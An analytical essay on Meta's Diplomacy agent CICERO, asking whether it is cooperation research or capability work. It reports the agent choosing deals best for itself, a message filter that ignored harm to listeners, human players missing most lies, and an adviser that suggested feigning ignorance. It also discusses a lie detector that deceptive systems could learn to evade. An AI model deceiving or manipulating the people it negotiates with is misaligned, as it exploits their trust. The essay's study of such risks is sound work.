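It would be fairer to look at the share of the gains that CICERO's allies received. In the earlier example, England and France can work together to take Holland from Germany. England gets 89% of their combined gain if it takes Holland itself, but only 2% if France does. Researchers could estimate the ally's share for each deal that CICERO made and compare it with what the allies of strong human players receive. Meta had the game records, and CICERO's value model could have estimated the gains.

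Bakhtin and colleagues published no figure for how well CICERO's allies did. The closest is their count of coordinated support orders, which combines the support CICERO gave with the support it received. Its allies may have done reasonably well, because CICERO proposed only moves that people would plausibly make, and people seldom accept a deal that gives them nothing. But among plausible proposals it chose the one best for itself.

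### Skills that serve honest and dishonest uses

Dafoe and colleagues devoted a section of the 2020 agenda to the harm that cooperative skill can do. One danger they describe is that a group may cooperate at the expense of outsiders. Their examples include criminals who rely on cryptocurrencies and dark-web reputation systems, and bidders who collude in an auction. Every successful deal in Diplomacy comes at other players' expense. When France helps England take Holland, the two allies together gain seven points and Germany loses slightly more. An agent that learned cooperation only from this game would never encounter a deal that benefits everyone, as ordinary trade often does.

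Another danger is coercion, which the agenda defines as getting something from others through threats or force. To cooperate where interests conflict, an agent has to learn to send messages that others believe and to recognize when others are being dishonest. Dafoe and colleagues point out that "coercive communication benefits from the same abilities".

Some parts of CICERO favor honest uses more than others. The link between its messages and its plans helps a partner, who can act on what CICERO intends to do. But this link depended on Meta's researchers choosing to always give the language model CICERO's real plan. The model could have written an equally convincing message for a false plan, because its training data included lies labeled with the plans they stated. The filter that compared messages by expected score is more useful for manipulation, because it ignored any harm a message did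 to the listener.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that the same control over language that could help someone commit fraud could also help teach a person a new skill, and that the people who steer a system may have harmful intentions. They thought CICERO's own potential for manipulation was limited because its intents covered only plans in a board game. They called for more research on safeguards before real-world deployment, but proposed no way to find out whether the technology would help teaching or fraud more.

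Dafoe and colleagues are more optimistic in their 2020 agenda. They hypothesize that gains in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm if they are large and widely shared. People who cooperate benefit directly, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched. They also suggest that skill at cheap talk favors cooperation, because listeners can ignore a channel that does them no good.

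These arguments don't apply well to CICERO's league. Gains in coercive skill cancel out only if both sides improve, but only one player at each table was a program. Listeners can ignore harmful talk only if they recognize it, but the people in the 2024 games missed nearly all the lies they were told.

*Cooperative AI*, an essay about beginners' confusions about the field, concedes that the skills useful for cooperation are also needed for deception, manipulation and extortion. It argues that other AI research is developing these skills anyway, so the field should study them and try to promote their beneficial uses. By that standard, the studies that analyzed CICERO fit the field better than the project that built it.

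### Code for everyone, messages by application

Meta published CICERO's code along with the paper, but not the archive of human messages. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that only the paper's authors could use the messages, and only for this research, and that Meta would not release them publicly. They were worried about privacy, because outsiders can sometimes extract training text from a language model. The website that supplied the games had already removed personal details automatically, and this method missed nothing when checked against 100 games that people had redacted by hand. However, Meta said in its announcement that researchers could apply for limited access by submitting a proposal.

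Wongkamjan and colleagues received access to more than 40,000 games, and they thanked Meta for the commitment to open science that made their independent test possible. If Meta had kept the agent to itself, nobody outside the company could have measured its persuasiveness or counted its broken promises. Meta's openness is the best evidence that it wanted others to learn from CICERO.

Publishing the code also made it available to people who might misuse it, but the risk seems small. CICERO can only play Diplomacy, and a fraudster would get more help from an ordinary chatbot. The agent is also expensive to run. Gu and colleagues needed a high-end graphics processor with more than 35 gigabytes of memory, which they list as an obstacle for Diplomacy players and researchers. For the same reason, the release has mostly benefited people in well-equipped laboratories.

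### An adviser for beginners

Gu and colleagues used the code to help human players directly. Their adviser, Pholus, is named after a centaur because it pairs a person with a machine. It follows a player's game without taking part and revises its advice each time the player sends a message. The study covered 1,070 player turns over 117 hours of play.

The researchers looked in university board game clubs for beginners who had never played Diplomacy. In five games, beginners received suggested moves and messages. Only one player was eliminated, though three or four usually are in a game. In the other four games, the beginners finished with more supply centers than they started with.

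The results are encouraging, but they don't establish how much of the beginners' survival was due to the advice. There were only five games, and because the kind of advice changed at random every turn, no group of beginners played whole games without help.

Players did not always follow the adviser. At the start of a turn, 80% of beginners' planned moves matched its suggestions, and by the end of the turn that share had fallen by about a tenth. Veterans accepted only 6.4% of the suggested moves.

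In one game, a person playing Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. When Russia asked about the attack, the adviser suggested that Italy feign ignorance, with replies such as "I thought you were lying". The player ignored this and, on their own initiative, asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept the city. The researchers picked this case to illustrate a difference in objectives, so it doesn't show how often the adviser recommended evasion.

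Noam Brown, one of the leaders of Meta's project, said on Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that he too learned about the game from CICERO, because it sometimes made moves that people typically wouldn't. He won the World Diplomacy Championship in 2025 without using CICERO during the tournament.

All of this helped people play better, which is different from helping them cooperate. Whatever a beginner gains from advice, the other players lose.

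### A detector for deceptive offers

The lie detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues built in 2025 more plausibly serves cooperation, since people can make deals more safely if they know which offers to distrust. The researchers compared it with other methods on the same 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies.

| Method | Share of flagged messages that were lies | Share of lies found |
|---|---|---|
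| CICERO's value model and a text classifier | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| The same, with proposals corrected by hand | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1, judging each message | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1, comparing promises with the orders CICERO predicted | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| An older detector that did not use CICERO | 26.3% | 17.1% |

The detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, 41 of which contained no concrete proposal for it to evaluate. Llama, a general-purpose language model, found more lies but also flagged 412 truthful messages as lies.

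The researchers wanted to create what they call friction, a warning that makes a person think before accepting a suspicious offer. They wrote that their goal was to catch as many lies as possible, but their detector misses three out of four, though it rarely raises a false alarm. A player could take its warnings seriously but should not assume an offer is honest because there was no warning.

They also ran the detector on the games Meta had shared. It flagged 1.4% of the messages, and human reviewers judged 73% of those deceptive. If about 5% of the messages were lies, as in the games where players had labelled their own, the detector found roughly a fifth of them. The reviewers could check only promises about orders. The researchers have not yet tested whether the warnings help people during a game.

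CICERO's value model was built to help an agent win, but the detector used it to help protect people from being cheated. A dishonest program could also calculate the detector's bait, switch and edge for every possible offer, then choose the one that looked best to its victim while benefiting itself most. Wongkamjan and colleagues call their work a "double-edged sword" because it may help future systems hide their deception. The detector's usefulness outside Diplomacy is uncertain, since it needs a model that can estimate what each outcome is worth to each side, and few real negotiations have one.

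### DARPA's interest in negotiation and deception

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) took an interest in Diplomacy before CICERO appeared. Its October 2021 notice, *SHADE* (Stabilizing Hostilities through Arbitration and Diplomatic Engagement), invited proposals for agents that negotiate with several parties. It sought technology for "improved strategic decision-making, collaboration, and deception", and limited each award to $1 million.

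According to *ALLAN*, a University of Maryland page about one of the SHADE projects, SHADE would use a game based on Diplomacy to develop techniques for handling deception, collusion and profiling in negotiations. Jordan Boyd-Graber led the Maryland team, which included Feng Gu, Jonathan May and three other researchers who later worked with him on the 2024 study of CICERO.

*Game Night*, Cunningham's article for the Texas Advanced Computing Center, reports that seven teams in the program spent 18 months building agents. Each game in the final tournament had two human players and five bots. Justin Drake, who worked at the computing center, said the aim was for AI to take part in processes such as "negotiation, coercion, and alliance formation". Boyd-Graber said that "if we're not doing it, other people will" and defended the research as a way to learn to detect misinformation and deception.

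The 2024 study lists two DARPA agreements. One also paid for the adviser and the lie detector under FACT, a program described in DARPA's *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions*. FACT is meant to stop people from trusting AI too readily. Its researchers look for moments when a system should slow a conversation down, for example by asking, "Have you explored other options?" The other agreement probably belongs to the SHADE program, given the overlap in people and subject, though the study doesn't name it.

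Meta built CICERO in its own laboratory, and DARPA funded research that examined it, so DARPA's interest is weak evidence of Meta's motives. But it does confirm a concern raised in the 2020 agenda, that an organization can want the same technology to improve both collaboration and deception. The CICERO studies that DARPA funded focused mostly on protection against deception, through detection, warnings and measurement.

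### From planning in games to reasoning models

Brown is the main link between CICERO and more capable AI. Before CICERO, he had helped build the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. In February 2023, while still at Meta, he observed in Imbue's podcast interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that companies were making language models larger but that the models still used a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Programs for poker and Go had improved greatly by computing longer before they acted, but their methods were "relatively domain specific". He thought a general method could bring "huge, huge gains".

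Brown later moved to OpenAI and worked on o1, the company's first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he said that ChatGPT answered almost at once, while game-playing programs got much better results when they could think for longer, and that he had joined OpenAI wanting to bring that ability to language models.

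CICERO looks like a step on this path. It combined a language model with a planner that did a lot of computation before each message. Someone who objects to research that speeds up AI could reasonably see it as preparation for the work that followed.

Two details weaken the case. CICERO's planner needed a shortlist of legal orders and an estimate of the score after each one, while reasoning models have neither and learn to think in ordinary language. In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford, Brown (2026) explained where reasoning models came from, starting with a poker program that lost to four professionals in 2015 and then turning to the benefits of planning in poker and Go. The text of his slides does not mention CICERO.

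Other people were working toward the same idea. Brown told Latent Space that he had expected reasoning in language models to take a long time, but that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, persuaded him it might not be so hard. OpenAI would probably have built reasoning models even if Meta had never worked on Diplomacy, though perhaps with a different team.

Brown has also moved away from CICERO's approach. He said its small language model had held the project back, and he now thinks large models learn to understand other agents without a separate component. He regards the software that people build around a model as a crutch, and CICERO consisted largely of such software. His view supports Branwen's prediction that most of the machinery would prove unnecessary, and it makes CICERO less important as capability work than Branwen's objection implied.

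In the same interview, Brown said that many AI safety researchers had contacted him after the release because they liked how controllable CICERO was. Its planned moves, or intents, let a person see what it was trying to do, and some of the researchers thought this was a promising way to make AI systems safe. This account comes from one of the project's leaders, and later Diplomacy agents did not use CICERO's intents. But requiring a system's words to match a plan that people can inspect could be useful well beyond the game.

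### One project, two kinds of research

The case for calling CICERO cooperation research is that Meta studied the kind of setting the 2020 agenda had recommended, with real people in their own language, and gave outsiders enough access to find the agent's faults. Meta's researchers also gave up an easy advantage by not having CICERO lie about its current plan.

The argument for calling CICERO capability work is that the researchers designed it to raise its own score, advertised its ability to persuade, and did not measure how its allies fared. On this view, an agent that is honest only when honesty helps it score is competing with people, even when it needs them as partners.

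CICERO can be both cooperation research and capability work, because cooperation is itself a capability. Brown, who lists multi-agent AI among his subjects at OpenAI, told Latent Space that his team is interested in both its collaborative and its competitive sides. He compared today's AI systems to cavemen, and expects that billions of them, working together and competing over a long time, could achieve far more than any one of them. On that view, teaching agents to cooperate is also one of the most direct ways to make AI more powerful.

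Meta could have made CICERO's contribution to cooperation much clearer by testing a version that chose its proposals by the bargaining rule of DeepMind's agents, which favors deals that are good for both sides. That version might have scored lower in the league, or it might have won more loyal allies and scored higher. Either result would have shown how treating partners fairly affects an agent's score. Bakhtin and colleagues report no such test.
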